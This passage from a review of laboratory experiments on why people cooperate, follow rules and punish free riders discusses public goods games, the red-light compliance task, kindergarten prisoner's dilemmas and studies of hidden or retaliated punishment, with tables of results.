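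The tables don't show which motive leads people to match others, but Cheung's own experiment narrows the possibilities a little. His 123 participants played in groups of three and stated a contribution for each combination of the other two players' contributions. They tended to contribute less when the others contributed unequally, even if the average was the same, for example when the others gave 0 and 4 points instead of 2 each.

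Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequality aversion predicts this, because a player who contributes more than the lowest contributor earns less than that person. A norm of contributing no more than the least generous member would also predict it.

### Whether conditional cooperators understand the game

The most serious objection is that many conditional cooperators may be selfish people who misunderstand the game. In everyday life, contributing to a joint project often benefits the contributor only if enough others join in. Someone who thinks a public goods game works this way will contribute more when others do, purely to earn more money.

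Burton-Chellew and his colleagues replaced the other players with computers and found that people match computers' contributions too. They argue that the supposed types of cooperator reflect differences in how well people understand the game.

Burton-Chellew and Guerin then tested the objection with 616 participants in Switzerland, in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*. Groups of four played nine rounds together and differed only in what they were shown after each round. If disappointment drives the usual decline in contributions, seeing others' contributions should matter most. If learning drives it, seeing one's own earnings should matter most.

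| What players learned after each round | Groups | Average fall in contributions per round |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 21 | 1.0 percentage points |
| **Others' contributions** | 53 | 1.9 points |
| **Their own earnings** | 40 | 3.6 points |
| **Both** | 40 | 3.4 points |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among players who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only others' contributions. They fell significantly faster when players saw their earnings as well as others' contributions than when they saw others' contributions alone (compare the second and fourth rows). A player who knows what the others contributed can calculate her own earnings, so showing them to her should make no difference if she understands the game.

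Participants also played one round with computers before the main game and one after it. They knew that the computers would contribute at random and that nobody else would gain, yet 82% contributed something in the first of these rounds, and the average contribution was 41%. Burton-Chellew and Guerin later asked whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should base her contribution on what others contribute. Only 25% correctly answered no, while 53% answered yes, which is about the usual share of conditional cooperators.

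Defenders of conditional cooperation reply that a game with computers is a different game, and that people may play it differently for unknown reasons. They might, for instance, treat computers as they are used to treating people. The Swiss data give this reply some support. Of the participants who answered the question about earnings correctly, 49% still contributed in the final round with computers. Either the question is a poor test of understanding, or people sometimes contribute when playing with computers for reasons other than confusion about payoffs.

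The information experiment avoids this problem because everyone played the main game with people. But it doesn't rule out an effect of seeing others' contributions. Contributions fell almost twice as fast when players saw others' contributions as when they saw nothing. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with an effect of about two percentage points per round. Seeing earnings might also do more than correct a mistake, because a player who already understands that contributing costs her money may mind it more when the result appears on her screen every round.

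At the end, 54% of those asked said their main motive had been to make as much money as possible, while 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes and 12% chose helping the group. People rarely exaggerate their selfishness, so the 54% is hard to dismiss. But the 40% who chose either of the other two motives are a large minority. Also, a selfish player in a fixed group may contribute early on for strategic reasons, without being confused.

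Other experiments suggest that confusion isn't the whole explanation. Cheung's participants had to answer many control questions correctly before they could start. They also responded to how equally the others contributed, whereas a player who cares only about money should respond to the total, since that is what affects her earnings.

In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's experiment, people who walked through the red lights didn't contribute less than others when groups were formed at random. This suggests that they weren't just quicker to notice what pays and stop contributing, since they would then have contributed less in any group. Weber and colleagues also cite a field study of Ethiopian forest groups, in which communities with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests. That would be surprising if the measure of conditional cooperation captured only confusion.

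Confusion probably accounts for a substantial part of conditional cooperation in the laboratory, and for much of the decline in contributions. The usual figure of 50 to 55% conditional cooperators is therefore a poor estimate of how many people match others out of fairness or respect for a norm. Researchers could estimate this better by having the same people fill in the contribution table for both human and computer partners, and looking at the difference.

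### Announcing a norm publicly or privately

Researchers who use a message to change beliefs also have to decide whether to deliver it privately or publicly. A player who reads privately that most people consider full contributions fair doesn't learn whether her group has read the same thing. If the experimenter announces it publicly, she also knows that the others know it, and that they know she does. Economists call this *common knowledge*, and it should help people follow a norm if they will do so only when others do.

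Luckner, Álvarez-Benjumea and colleagues (2025), in *When Public Information Backfires*, compared the two in a public goods game where two members of each group began with 10 points and two with 20. Every point contributed returned 0.3 points to each member. Participants read that people in an earlier experiment had most often considered it fairest for everyone to contribute everything. If all four did so, each would end with 0.3 × 60 = 18 points, so compared with nobody contributing, the poorer members would gain 8 points and the richer ones would lose 2.

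Making the message public didn't increase compliance with the norm, and it reduced compliance among the poorer members, who had the most to gain if everyone followed it. These members may have doubted that the richer members would accept a loss, or they may have expected the richer members to comply and relied on their contributions. The effect also depended on how strongly members identified with their group, so it may not carry over to other settings.

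Even if publicity had raised contributions, norm conformity wouldn't have been the only possible reason. A player who contributes little after a private message can hope that others will think she never saw it, but after a public announcement, anyone who learns of her choice can conclude that she knowingly broke the norm. Publicity can therefore strengthen concern for reputation as well as beliefs about what others will do. To separate these effects, an experimenter could announce the norm publicly in every group but reveal individual contributions in only half of them. If publicity works only through beliefs, it should raise contributions just as much in the groups where individual contributions stay hidden.

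## Studies that examine several motives together

Most of the experiments so far vary one motive at a time. They differ in game, stakes and participants, so comparing the effect of a fine in one with the effect of a norm in another is weak evidence of which motive is stronger. A few studies avoid this problem by varying several motives within a single task.

The largest of these studies is *Why people follow rules*, for which Gächter and colleagues ran four series of online experiments with 14,034 people. Most were Americans who did small paid jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers sort the reasons for following a rule into four kinds: respect for the rule itself, incentives such as fines or a good reputation, beliefs about what others do and approve of, and concern for anyone a violation would hurt. They began with a task that gave people as few of these reasons as possible, then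 added others.

### A red light with nobody watching

Participants move a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finish line. They start with 20 points, worth $1 in total, and lose a point every second until they finish. According to the instructions, the rule is to wait until the light turns green, which takes 12 seconds, but participants can click to move on at any time without penalty. Gächter and colleagues report that people typically earned 35 cents if they waited and 85 if they didn't, so obeying the rule cost about 50 cents. The task is a shorter version of Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's walk past five lights.

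A participant who breaks the rule by moving early harms nobody, so she has no victim who might retaliate, and an altruist has no reason to wait. No other participant sees her choice, and the researchers can't identify her. Her remaining possible reasons to wait are her beliefs about other people and any respect she has for the rule.

Of the 4,970 people who went straight from the instructions to the task, 70% waited for the green light. Another 2,762 people first had to calculate how much they would earn by waiting and by moving early, and 58% of them waited. Some people in the first group therefore probably complied because they hadn't thought about the cost, although the calculation may also have led the second group to think that money was what mattered. In a version without a traffic light, where the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, 60% complied, so habits from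 real roads can't explain much of the result.

Confusion doesn't explain much of the compliance either. A group of 420 people each did the task alone three times. Among those who had answered the questions about earnings, compliance was 50% the first time, 63% the second and 59% the third. If people had waited because they didn't realise that waiting would lose them points, compliance should have fallen once they saw their points run down. In public goods games, by contrast, contributions usually fall with practice.

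### What people believed about the rule

The researchers then measured beliefs about the rule among people who hadn't done the task. Using Krupka and Weber's method, they paid 99 spectators to rate each choice as most others would. Nearly 80% rated waiting as very socially appropriate, and 90% rated moving early as somewhat or very inappropriate. Another 95 spectators guessed how many participants had waited, and their median guess of 60% was about right. So even a pointless rule led people to expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaking it.

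To find out whether such beliefs affect behaviour, Gächter and colleagues used the strategy method with 317 other people. Each chose between following the rule and breaking it in five scenarios, knowing what each choice would pay. The scenarios differed in how many others followed the rule for about half of the people, and in how many others disapproved of breaking it for the rest. Each person's pay depended on their choice in the one scenario that matched the result of an earlier experiment.

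| What varied | Complied at 0–20% | Complied at 81–100% | Always complied | Never complied | Complied above some threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of others who follow the rule** | 28.5% | 56% | 20% | 34% | 31% |
| **Share of others who disapprove of breaking it** | 35% | 56% | 19% | 29% | 30% |

The remaining people showed no consistent threshold. Both kinds of belief mattered. Descriptive beliefs mattered slightly more, but the difference was only just statistically significant. This is a cleaner comparison than the conflicting studies of messages to dictators, because the two sets of scenarios had almost the same wording and the same payoffs.

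A hypothetical percentage may influence people less than watching others break a rule. In a further experiment, 7,312 people did the task alone and then repeated it, either alone again or with one to six other circles that replayed the moves of earlier participants. Of those who saw no peers, 77% waited the second time. Watching only obedient peers made no clear difference, perhaps because people already expected most others to obey. Watching a single peer break the rule reduced compliance by 14 percentage points, and watching six peers all break it reduced compliance by 22 points. But 55% still waited after seeing all six go through on red.

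Some of the effect persisted when participants did the task a third time, alone again, so the sight of moving circles can't fully explain why they clicked. It is less clear why they followed the violators. When Gächter and colleagues showed raters six violators, 42% considered breaking the rule at least somewhat appropriate, compared with about 10% of raters who saw no peers. Seeing violators therefore changed normative beliefs as well as descriptive ones. It may also have reassured participants who had suspected a hidden penalty. The violators were anonymous strangers, so the experiment can't show whether people respond differently to violations by members of their own group.

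### Adding a charity and a fine

The last series added reasons to obey the rule one at a time, with about 500 people in each version. The first version was the basic task. In the second, the researchers set aside $1 for the Red Cross and cancelled the donation if the participant broke the rule by moving early. The third kept the donation and added a 10% chance that a computer would check the participant's choice and take all her earnings if she had moved early. The fourth raised that chance to 90%. The table also shows how much more a person would earn on average by moving early, using the typical payments of 35 and 85 cents.

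| Version | Average gain from breaking the rule | Complied | Complied whatever others did or thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic task** | 50 cents | 55% | 27% |
| **Donation at stake** | 50 cents | 61% | 39% |
| **Donation and 10% chance of a fine** | 41.5 cents | 62% | 41% |
| **Donation and 90% chance of a fine** | −26.5 cents | 78% | 57% |

The figures in the last column come from separate participants who answered the strategy-method questions.

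The donation raised compliance by about 7 points, which is the study's estimate of how much concern for others adds. The 10% chance of a fine had no detectable effect, while the 90% chance raised compliance by 16 points. This is roughly how people would behave if they weighed the fine as a cost. With these payments, a person who cares only about average earnings should wait once the chance of inspection exceeds 59%, which is far above 10% and far below 90%.

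Not all participants behaved that way. Even with a 90% chance of inspection, 22% moved early, and some of them may have been gambling that they wouldn't be inspected. In the strategy-method version, 6% broke the rule regardless of how many others followed it or disapproved of breaking it, which looks more like defiance or confusion.

A fine can also make people expect more obedience from others. Gächter and colleagues found that spectators' estimates of how many people would comply were about 14 points higher with the 90% fine than in the basic task. In the basic task, each extra point of compliance by others raised a person's own compliance by about 0.24 points. Multiplying the two gives roughly 3 points of the 23-point rise in compliance between the first version and the last. This rough calculation suggests that most of the effect didn't depend on people expecting others to obey.

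A computer imposes the fine and the Red Cross can't respond, so the fine isn't strictly retaliation. The experiment isolates the material part of a threat from anger, revenge and uncertainty about how another person will react, which all matter when a responder can reject an offer.

### Is the rest respect for rules?

At baseline, 27% of people said they would obey whatever the scenario. Gächter and colleagues take this, by elimination, as a sign of intrinsic respect for the rule, since these people faced no fine, their choice affected nobody, and they didn't change it when others' behaviour or opinions changed. When the researchers combined these answers with those from their earlier strategy-method experiment, the figure fell to 22 or 23%, which they describe as a lower bound.

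The argument by elimination behind the 27% figure is incomplete, because each person answered questions about others' behaviour or about others' approval, but never both. Someone who would wait at a red light even if everybody else went through might stop waiting if she learned that nobody minded. The 27% is an average of the share who ignored others' behaviour in one group and the share who ignored others' approval in the other, so the share who would ignore both could be smaller. Asking the same people about every combination of behaviour and approval would settle this.

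Patience may explain some of the waiting in the live task, since people who described themselves as patient were more likely to wait. A reviewer of the paper by Gächter and colleagues objected that waiting takes self-control as well as respect for rules. But the strategy-method questions involved no waiting. People only had to choose, with the payments in front of them, and about a fifth or more still chose to follow the rule and take 35 cents every time.

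The experimenter's influence is harder to rule out. Like Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, the researchers accept that people may wait because the experimenter told them to, and count this as following the rule. That is reasonable in a study of rules in general, but the experimenter's influence matters more for explaining cooperation, because doing what an authority asks is different from doing what one's peers do or approve of. In a public goods game, nobody in charge tells the players how much to contribute.

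Reviewers also objected that workers on Mechanical Turk might fear a bad approval rating for breaking the rule, since only workers with a rating of at least 90% could take part. If so, some of the apparent respect for rules was concern for reputation. To check the online results, the researchers repeated the task in a Nottingham laboratory with 103 students, who had no rating to lose, and 60% of them waited. But the experimenter there knew who the students were, which gave them a different reason to behave well. Compliance was similar online and in the laboratory, so it is unlikely that either worry explains most of it. A double-blind version with no ratings would be a better test.

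Reputation is also the only major motive that the researchers removed and did not reintroduce. They could have shown a participant's choice to other people or to a later partner, and compared the effect with that of the donation and the fine. Without such a version, the study can't show how much reputation would add, or whether it would change the behaviour of people who already wait when no one is watching.

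The order of the steps also affects how large each step's effect looks. Everyone who faced a fine also had a donation at stake, so the 16 points measure what a likely fine adds when people already have a charity to consider. Only 38% were still breaking the rule at that point, and the stronger fine stopped about two-fifths of them. Gächter and colleagues point out that incentives shifted compliance by less than social expectations did, which made a difference of 20 to 25 points. That comparison makes social expectations look more powerful because it contrasts a case where hardly anyone complies with one where nearly everyone does. The same data imply that a person whose estimate of others' compliance rose from 50% to 70% would be only about 5 points more likely to comply herself.

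The task also isn't a social dilemma. When others cheat, a contributor to a public good can lose money and may stop contributing, but a person waiting at the red light loses no money. The study offers only weak evidence that behavior in the two situations is related. Participants who said they would cooperate only with a cooperator in a hypothetical prisoner's dilemma were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to wait at the light. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov provide better evidence with their finding that groups of rule-followers sustain their contributions.

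When the researchers repeated the task in 2021 with 381 people from Mechanical Turk, only 25% complied. Gächter and colleagues discount this result because 60% of the participants had internet addresses that suggested they were hiding their location, and 40% said they had done a similar task before. Those are good reasons to distrust the sample, but compliance was still only 32% among people who said the task was new to them. Repetitions on other platforms found rates of 58% among Americans and 55% among Swedes, so the main result looks sound, though the percentage depends on who takes part.

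In most of these samples, a majority of people followed a costly rule when the usual reasons for doing so were absent or very weak. It is therefore risky to treat cooperation in an anonymous one-shot game as a sign of altruism, particularly if the instructions hint at what players ought to do.

### Reciprocity and punishment among young children

Another way to avoid the problem of order is to compare each mechanism separately with the same control. *The roots of cooperation* (Bašić, Bindra and colleagues, 2024) did this with 929 children aged 3 to 6 in Austrian kindergartens. The children played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma on tablets, with cartoon figures representing the players. In each round a child could keep one token or give her partner two, and she could later exchange her tokens for small presents. The main results come from the 814 children who passed a test of whether they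 understood the game.

| Version | Partner | What the version adds | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | New each round | Nothing | 29% |
| **Direct reciprocity** | Same throughout | Each child sees what the partner did to her before | 28% |
| **Indirect reciprocity** | New each round | Each child sees what the partner did to others before | 24% |
| **Third-party punishment** | New each round | An outsider can wipe out a defector's earnings for the round | 68% |

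The direct version gives a child reason to fear losing her partner's cooperation, and the indirect version gives her a reputation with children she hasn't met yet. Neither version raised cooperation. Punishment more than doubled it, and most of the difference appeared in the first round, when 64% cooperated with an outsider present, compared with 21 to 23% in the other versions. Experience added to the effect, since 61% of the children who lost their tokens after defecting cooperated in the next round, compared with 35% of those who defected and kept them.

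Even very young children responded to how a partner had behaved, although the averages do not show it. Bašić and colleagues gave each partner a score that rose by one for every act of cooperation and fell by one for every defection. With a fixed partner, each extra point made a child about 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate. The effect was weaker with changing partners. Since fewer than a quarter of the children cooperated at the start, those who copied their partners mostly copied defection. A mechanism can therefore influence individual choices without changing the average.

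Fear of a fine may not fully explain why the children cooperated, because a child who expected her partner to defect would still have earned more by defecting. The outsiders who could punish defection were children who had finished playing another version, and 55% of them gave up a token to do so. A child who defected on a cooperator therefore kept her 3 tokens 45% of the time, for an average of 1.35, while cooperating would have earned her 2. If her partner defected, she earned an average of 0.45 tokens by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Overall, cooperating earned more only if the chance that her partner would cooperate was above 41%.

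The threat of punishment may have worked partly by making children expect one another to cooperate. The researchers didn't ask about these expectations, because kindergarten teachers warned that the questions would exceed the children's attention span. Older children and those with higher scores on a reasoning test responded more strongly to the threat, as one would expect if they were working out which choice would benefit them most.

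The punishment version also introduced an onlooker along with the possible fine, so children may have wanted to look good. The rules allowed the outsider to punish only defection, which hinted fairly clearly that adults consider it wrong, and in the practice rounds the children saw cartoon monkeys punish defection. A version in which an outsider watched but could do nothing would have helped separate these influences. The researchers had ethical reasons for not letting children punish cooperation, but the restriction makes it harder to tell whether children cooperated because they feared a fine or because they had learned what was expected of them.

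The comparison of mechanisms also depends on how strong each one was. Losing every token more than half the time is a severe penalty, while the reputational incentive was the chance that a later partner in a five-round game would notice a good record and reward it. A milder fine or a longer game might have narrowed the gap.

Bašić and colleagues combined 264 effects on adults' cooperation from 105 publications. They measured each effect in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means average cooperation rose by half a standard deviation.

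| Mechanism | Number of effects | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Punishment** | 187 | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.75 |
| **Direct reciprocity** | 58 | 0.40 | 0.19 to 0.61 |
| **Indirect reciprocity** | 19 | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.33 |

The ranking is similar to the one among children, but reciprocity clearly increases cooperation among adults. Punishment had a larger effect among the children, at 0.99. The estimates for punishment and direct reciprocity are too close for their order to be certain, especially as they come from different studies with different games.

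The categories are also too broad to match single motives. The figure for direct reciprocity includes studies that let players meet before the game, made them less anonymous to their partners or revealed their contributions to their partners, all of which could work through social image. The figure for indirect reciprocity includes studies that allowed gossip or let people choose partners by reputation. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about which changes to a game raise cooperation than about which motives do.

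### Inferring motives from patterns of choice

Researchers can also remove sanctions and reputation from a game and try to separate the remaining motives. *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (Lugrin, Hu and Ruff, 2025) did this in Zurich with 575 people, of whom 500 made their own choices and 75 only rated other people's.

Two anonymous players each earned points in a time-guessing game. One of them, the decider, could then take a bonus of 2, 4 or 6 points, but this destroyed all the other player's points. If she declined the bonus, both kept their points. A few randomly selected rounds were paid out at one Swiss franc per point. The other player couldn't respond, and partners changed at random. In one experiment, some rounds were described differently. In these, a lottery had already destroyed the other player's points, and the decider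 could restore them by giving up the bonus.

Suppose the decider has *x* points, the other player has *y*, and the bonus is *b*. The model gives the advantage of declining the bonus as

Δ*U* = *k* + *γμ* min(*x*, *y*) + *γ*(1 − *μ*)(*y* − *δb*) − (1 − *γ*)*δb*.

The constant *k* is a general leaning towards kind or selfish choices, whatever the stakes. The weight *γ* measures how much the decider cares about the outcome for both players rather than her own bonus. If she cares about both players, *μ* describes whether she wants to protect whoever would end up worst off (*μ* = 1) or get the largest total (*μ* = 0). The parameter *δ* allows the bonus to be worth less to her when taking it means destroying points rather than failing to restore them.

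Suppose two deciders have 6 points each and face a bonus of 6, with *k* at zero, *γ* at 0.8 and *δ* at 1. One wants to protect the worst-off player and the other wants the largest total. If the other player has 8 points, declining the bonus is worth 3.6 to the first decider and 0.4 to the second, so both lean towards declining it. If the other player has only 4 points, declining is worth 2 to the first and −2.8 to the second, so only the first leans towards it. Researchers can't tell which aim a person has from a single kind act, but they can from her choices across dozens of payoff combinations.

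To test the method, Lugrin and colleagues simulated choices by artificial players with known weights, fitted the model to those choices and compared the estimates with the true values. The researchers report only that the correlation between the two was above 0.44 for every weight. That is enough to compare groups, but a correlation near 0.44 would leave a good deal of uncertainty about any one person's weights.

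They then used a statistical method to sort the participants into four types.

| Type | Share | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency-sensitive** | 41% | Takes the bonus when it exceeds the other player's loss |
| **Cost-sensitive** | 24% | Declines small bonuses and takes large ones |
| **Unconditionally selfish** | 20% | Nearly always takes the bonus |
| **Harm-sensitive** | 15% | Takes the bonus only when the other player has little to lose |

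The estimated weights varied continuously from person to person, so the borders between the types are drawn partly for convenience. But the types were fairly stable. New participants formed similar groups, and 73% of them stayed in the same group after learning how others had behaved.

All four types had much the same idea of what others consider appropriate. Lugrin and colleagues asked people to make choices and also to rate them, again using Krupka and Weber's method. More people were selfish in situations where raters were more forgiving of selfishness, so average ratings predicted average behaviour well. But a person's own ratings only weakly predicted her own choices. The correlation was −0.15 in one experiment, which could be due to chance, and −0.36 in a larger one, where people who considered selfishness more acceptable were somewhat less generous.

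Knowing the norm therefore doesn't explain why some people are generous and others selfish. Norms may still matter, because people who agree about a norm can differ in how much they care about following it, as in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's model. In any case, ratings that hardly vary between people can't explain much of the variation in their behaviour. It is more telling that a model based on the ratings predicted choices less well than the one based on payoffs, because it didn't capture how strongly people responded to the size of the other player's loss.

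People may rely more on norms when a rule is explicit and more on consequences when they can see who gets hurt. This could explain why the Zurich result seems to conflict with the red-light experiments, in which most people obeyed a norm that had no consequences for anyone. The red-light instructions stated a rule and gave people no victim to think about, while the Zurich experiment had a victim but no stated rule.

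Norms did matter when participants learned something new about them. Lugrin and colleagues showed 358 people the choices or ratings of selected earlier participants. Kind choices became 6.5 points more common after people saw generous behaviour and 5.4 points more common after they saw strict ratings. They became 10.7 points less common after people saw selfish behaviour, but only 2.8 points less common after they saw lenient ratings. The lenient ratings didn't noticeably change what participants thought was appropriate, so this last result can't show whether those beliefs affect choices.

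The harm-sensitive people, who were the kindest to begin with, reacted most to seeing selfish behaviour, and their rate of kind choices fell by 19 points. The unconditionally selfish people didn't respond to any of the information, although they understood it. The researchers suggest that fines might affect them more, but the experiment had no fines and so couldn't test this.

The model also doesn't explain why a person has particular weights. Someone with a high *k* may have adopted a norm of not harming others, or may be generous out of habit or because the experimenters will see her data. Someone who protects the worst-off player may feel for him or may be following a rule about fairness. The estimates describe how choices change with the payoffs, and several motives could produce the same estimates.

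This limitation is greater still for artificial agents. SODE (2026) applies separate tests of reciprocity, response to reputation and observability to agents that run on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Separate tests are sensible because an agent might return cooperation without responding to a partner's reputation or to being observed. But a language model learns from human writing, in which people often return favours and behave better when others are watching. If an agent cooperates more when observed, the test has shown how it responds, but other evidence would be needed to establish that it has anything like a person's wish to be well thought of.

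## Experiments on why people punish

Punishing a free rider can itself be a social dilemma. When a man pushes into a queue, everyone behind him gains if he moves, whether or not they said anything, but telling him off may start an argument, so each of them would rather somebody else did it. The motives that might explain cooperation therefore apply here too. A woman in the queue may keep quiet because she fears the man's reaction. She may speak up because the others will admire her, or hold back because they might think her aggressive. Or she may do whatever people in that queue usually do.

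She may also want to teach the man a lesson, get even with him or stop him from ending up ahead of her. As Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) point out in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, one fine can serve all of these purposes in most games. A free rider has hurt the other players and earned more than they have, and each coin a player spends on a fine typically takes three from the free rider.

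### Fear of counter-punishment

Fehr and Gächter never told players who had fined them, which protected punishers from revenge. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let players fine the people who had just fined them. Cooperators became less willing to fine free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that couldn't fine anyone. According to an early draft, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, average contributions fell about as fast as they did without fines, both in groups that stayed together and in groups whose members changed.

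Fear of retaliation is the obvious explanation, but players also learned who had fined them, and some may have held back because they didn't want free riders to know who had imposed the fine. An experiment that identified punishers but didn't allow retaliation would help separate the two motives.

Kamei and Putterman also worry, in *In Broad Daylight*, that players may think the experimenter expects them to hit back if the only decision in a stage is how much to do so. They compared eight versions of a game in which the same four people played together for 15 rounds. Six versions let players respond to earlier fines, which harmed cooperation in only one. In that version, players saw only the fines they had received, had a separate stage for hitting back, and saw no record of earlier rounds. When players could see all the fines in the group, past and present, and had an extra stage in which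 they could fine anybody, they contributed and earned more than in a comparable game without the extra stage.

Kamei and Putterman attribute the difference to a change in who faced retaliation. When everyone could see all the fines, players retaliated much less against people who had fined a low contributor than against people who had fined a high one. A punisher therefore seems to have less to fear if others can see that the fine was deserved. Andrighetto et al. also found no sign that counter-punishment lowers cooperation when players keep the same identifiers throughout. Whether players could communicate mattered much more. However, Andrighetto et al. had to compare their results with those of earlier experiments, which is weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment.

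People might also punish free riders because they fear being fined if they don't. Some theorists use this idea to explain how a taste for punishing could have evolved. Kamei and Putterman found little evidence of such fines. They also cite an experiment by Cinyabuguma and co-authors in which players could fine one another for their earlier fines. Players who had fined high contributors received about three times as many fines as those who had fined low contributors, and those who had fined nobody received the fewest. In these experiments, fear of retaliation is mainly a reason not to punish.

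### Punishing in front of an audience

In *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*, Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien (2007) let outsiders pay to punish people who had behaved badly in a game, and varied how many others would know about their decision. Outsiders punished more when somebody would know, even if it was only the experimenter.

An audience can have this effect only if people expect it to approve. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) describes a 2016 experiment by Jordan and colleagues in which an outsider could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money. Another player then decided how much money to entrust to the outsider. Players entrusted more to outsiders who had punished, and were right to, because punishers gave back a larger share.

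Punishing is therefore a signal of trustworthiness, but people may not punish for that reason. A fair-minded person may punish out of anger and later return the money out of fairness. Jordan and colleagues also found that people punished less when they could help someone instead. This fits the idea that they wanted to look trustworthy and saw helping as a better way to do it. But someone who cared only about putting things right might also prefer helping to punishing.

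Cross and colleagues used a language model to simulate the players and then hid the punishment from the player who had to decide whom to trust. The simulated outsiders punished 64.8% of the time in public and 48.9% in private. This 16-point drop is a prediction that researchers still have to test on people.

Audiences don't always approve of punishers. Li and Mifune (2023), in *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively*, asked 240 Japanese students to imagine a public goods game in which three players contributed everything and one contributed nothing. One of the contributors then spent 500 yen to take 1,500 yen from the free rider. The students rated this punisher as less trustworthy, likable and kind than the contributors who didn't punish, and were less willing to help the punisher with directions or heavy luggage.

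Earlier studies had mostly found that people think badly of punishers in public goods games but well of outsiders who punish. Li and Mifune tested whether the free rider's motives could explain this. Someone who keeps his money before knowing what the others will do may be afraid of being exploited, whereas someone who has already seen them contribute is just greedy. People might approve of punishment only when the free rider is greedy. In a second study, with 602 people, an outsider did the punishing in both a group game and a two-person game, and the free rider chose before, after or at the same time as the others. The raters thought worse of free riders who chose last, but their opinion of the punishers did not clearly change. They still preferred the non-punisher in the group game and the punisher in the two-person game.

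Both effects in the second study were small, and the raters were judging imaginary people. The punisher was an outsider in both games, so a suspicion that victims punish out of spite can't explain the difference. Li and Mifune suggest that the number of people involved may explain it, but nobody has yet tested this while holding the rest of the game constant.

Raters' opinions of punishers also depend on which trait they are asked to judge. Li and Mifune cite a study by Barclay in which people considered punishers trustworthy but not nice. Someone concerned about their social image could therefore punish in one game and hold back in another. If an audience made no difference on average, some people might still be punishing more when watched and others less.

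### Punishing because others do

Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020), in *Conditional punishment*, used the strategy method to test whether people adjust their punishment to what others do. They paired 999 American online workers for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 18 points each and mutual defection 16. If only one player defected, the defector got 25 and the cooperator 9. Each participant stated how many deduction points, from 0 to 10, she would assign to her partner if he defected. Each deduction point took 1 point from her and 3 from him.

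Participants answered this question for 11 situations, which differed in how earlier players of the same game had behaved. For about half of the participants, the situations differed in how many of those players had cooperated; for the rest, they differed in how severely those players had punished defectors. The earlier players had no stake in the outcome and never learned of it, so participants couldn't be trying to impress them or return a favour.

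Among participants who read about cooperation, 64% punished at least once, as did 55% of those who read about punishment. Some punishers assigned the same number of points in every situation. Others, whom Li and colleagues call norm enforcers, punished more when cooperation was more common. They assigned 1.6 points on average when almost nobody else had cooperated and 6.3 when almost everybody had. Conformist punishers punished more when others had punished more, assigning 0.8 points when others had assigned none and 6.5 when others had assigned the maximum of 10. They often matched others' average exactly, which suggests that they were copying others rather than forming a harsher opinion of defection.

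Among people who had cooperated and whose punishment never varied, the most common choice was 8 points. This left the punisher with 9 − 8 = 1 point and the defector with 25 − 24 = 1 point. Participants who had defected themselves rarely chose 8. Someone who wanted to deter or hurt a defector would have no particular reason to choose the amount that makes earnings equal, so many of these punishers probably disliked earning less than the defector.

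Li and colleagues also built a model to see what such people would do to a society. Its members cooperate if they expect more than half of the others to punish defectors. Let *I* be the share of people who always punish defectors, *N* the share who do so if most people cooperate, and *C* the share who do so if most people punish. If mistakes are very rare and everyone can see what everyone else does, cooperation wins in the long run when

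*I* + ½(*N* + *C*) > ½.

If 30% always punish, more than 40% must be norm enforcers or conformists. In simulations, conformists helped cooperation get started, because a few chance punishments could set off more. But they could also suddenly stop punishing. Norm enforcers did little until cooperation was common, and then kept it going.

If people punish only to enforce conformity, they should also punish cooperators when most people defect. Li and colleagues couldn't test this because their participants could punish only defectors. Philippsen and colleagues let people punish anyone, in two experiments with 544 and 495 participants. Everyone played 25 rounds that counted, each with a different simulated partner. Either 60% or 40% of a participant's partners cooperated, and the researchers truthfully told participants in the instructions which behaviour was more common.

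Cooperators punished defectors more when most partners cooperated, as Li and colleagues had found. But defectors rarely punished cooperators, even when most partners defected. Defectors punished cooperators slightly more when most partners cooperated, which is the opposite of what would be expected if they wanted conformity. Philippsen and colleagues suggest that lone defectors may resent people who make them look bad, especially when most people are cooperating.

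What others do therefore affects how much people punish defection, but it doesn't lead them to punish whatever is unusual. A 60% majority is a fairly weak norm, so a larger majority might have had more effect. The result also concerns beliefs about what most people do, not what they approve of. Participants who thought that most people approve of cooperating, even though most were defecting, could have been upholding a norm when they punished defectors.

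### Fines and refusals that stay hidden

A fine can teach a free rider to behave better, which benefits the punisher or the people the free rider meets next, but only if the free rider knows about it. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, ran a public goods game with 132 people in Boston. The groups changed every round, as in Fehr and Gächter's stranger sessions. Each token spent on a fine took 3 from its target. Players in the standard version learned after every round how much the others had fined them, while players in the hidden version learned only their total after ten rounds.

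In the hidden version, about 35% of players fined somebody in an average round, compared with 24% in the standard version. People who punish to influence later behaviour should have punished less in the hidden version. Players also contributed more in the hidden version, about 12 of their 20 tokens compared with 8.

The increase may not be real, because only two sessions used the standard version and four used the hidden one. Contributions in one of the hidden sessions were as low as in the standard sessions. But there is no sign of the large drop that hiding the fines should have caused if players fined free riders mainly to teach them. Some players might still have hoped to influence the next ten rounds, after everyone had seen their totals, but that can't explain why nearly a third of players fined somebody even in the last round.

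The result also matters for why people cooperate, because players who had never seen a fine contributed as if they expected one. In the hidden version, a player who contributed 10 tokens less than her group's average saved a net 6 tokens but lost about 6.6 more to fines, which left her slightly worse off. In the standard version she lost only about 3 more to fines, so free riding still left her better off.

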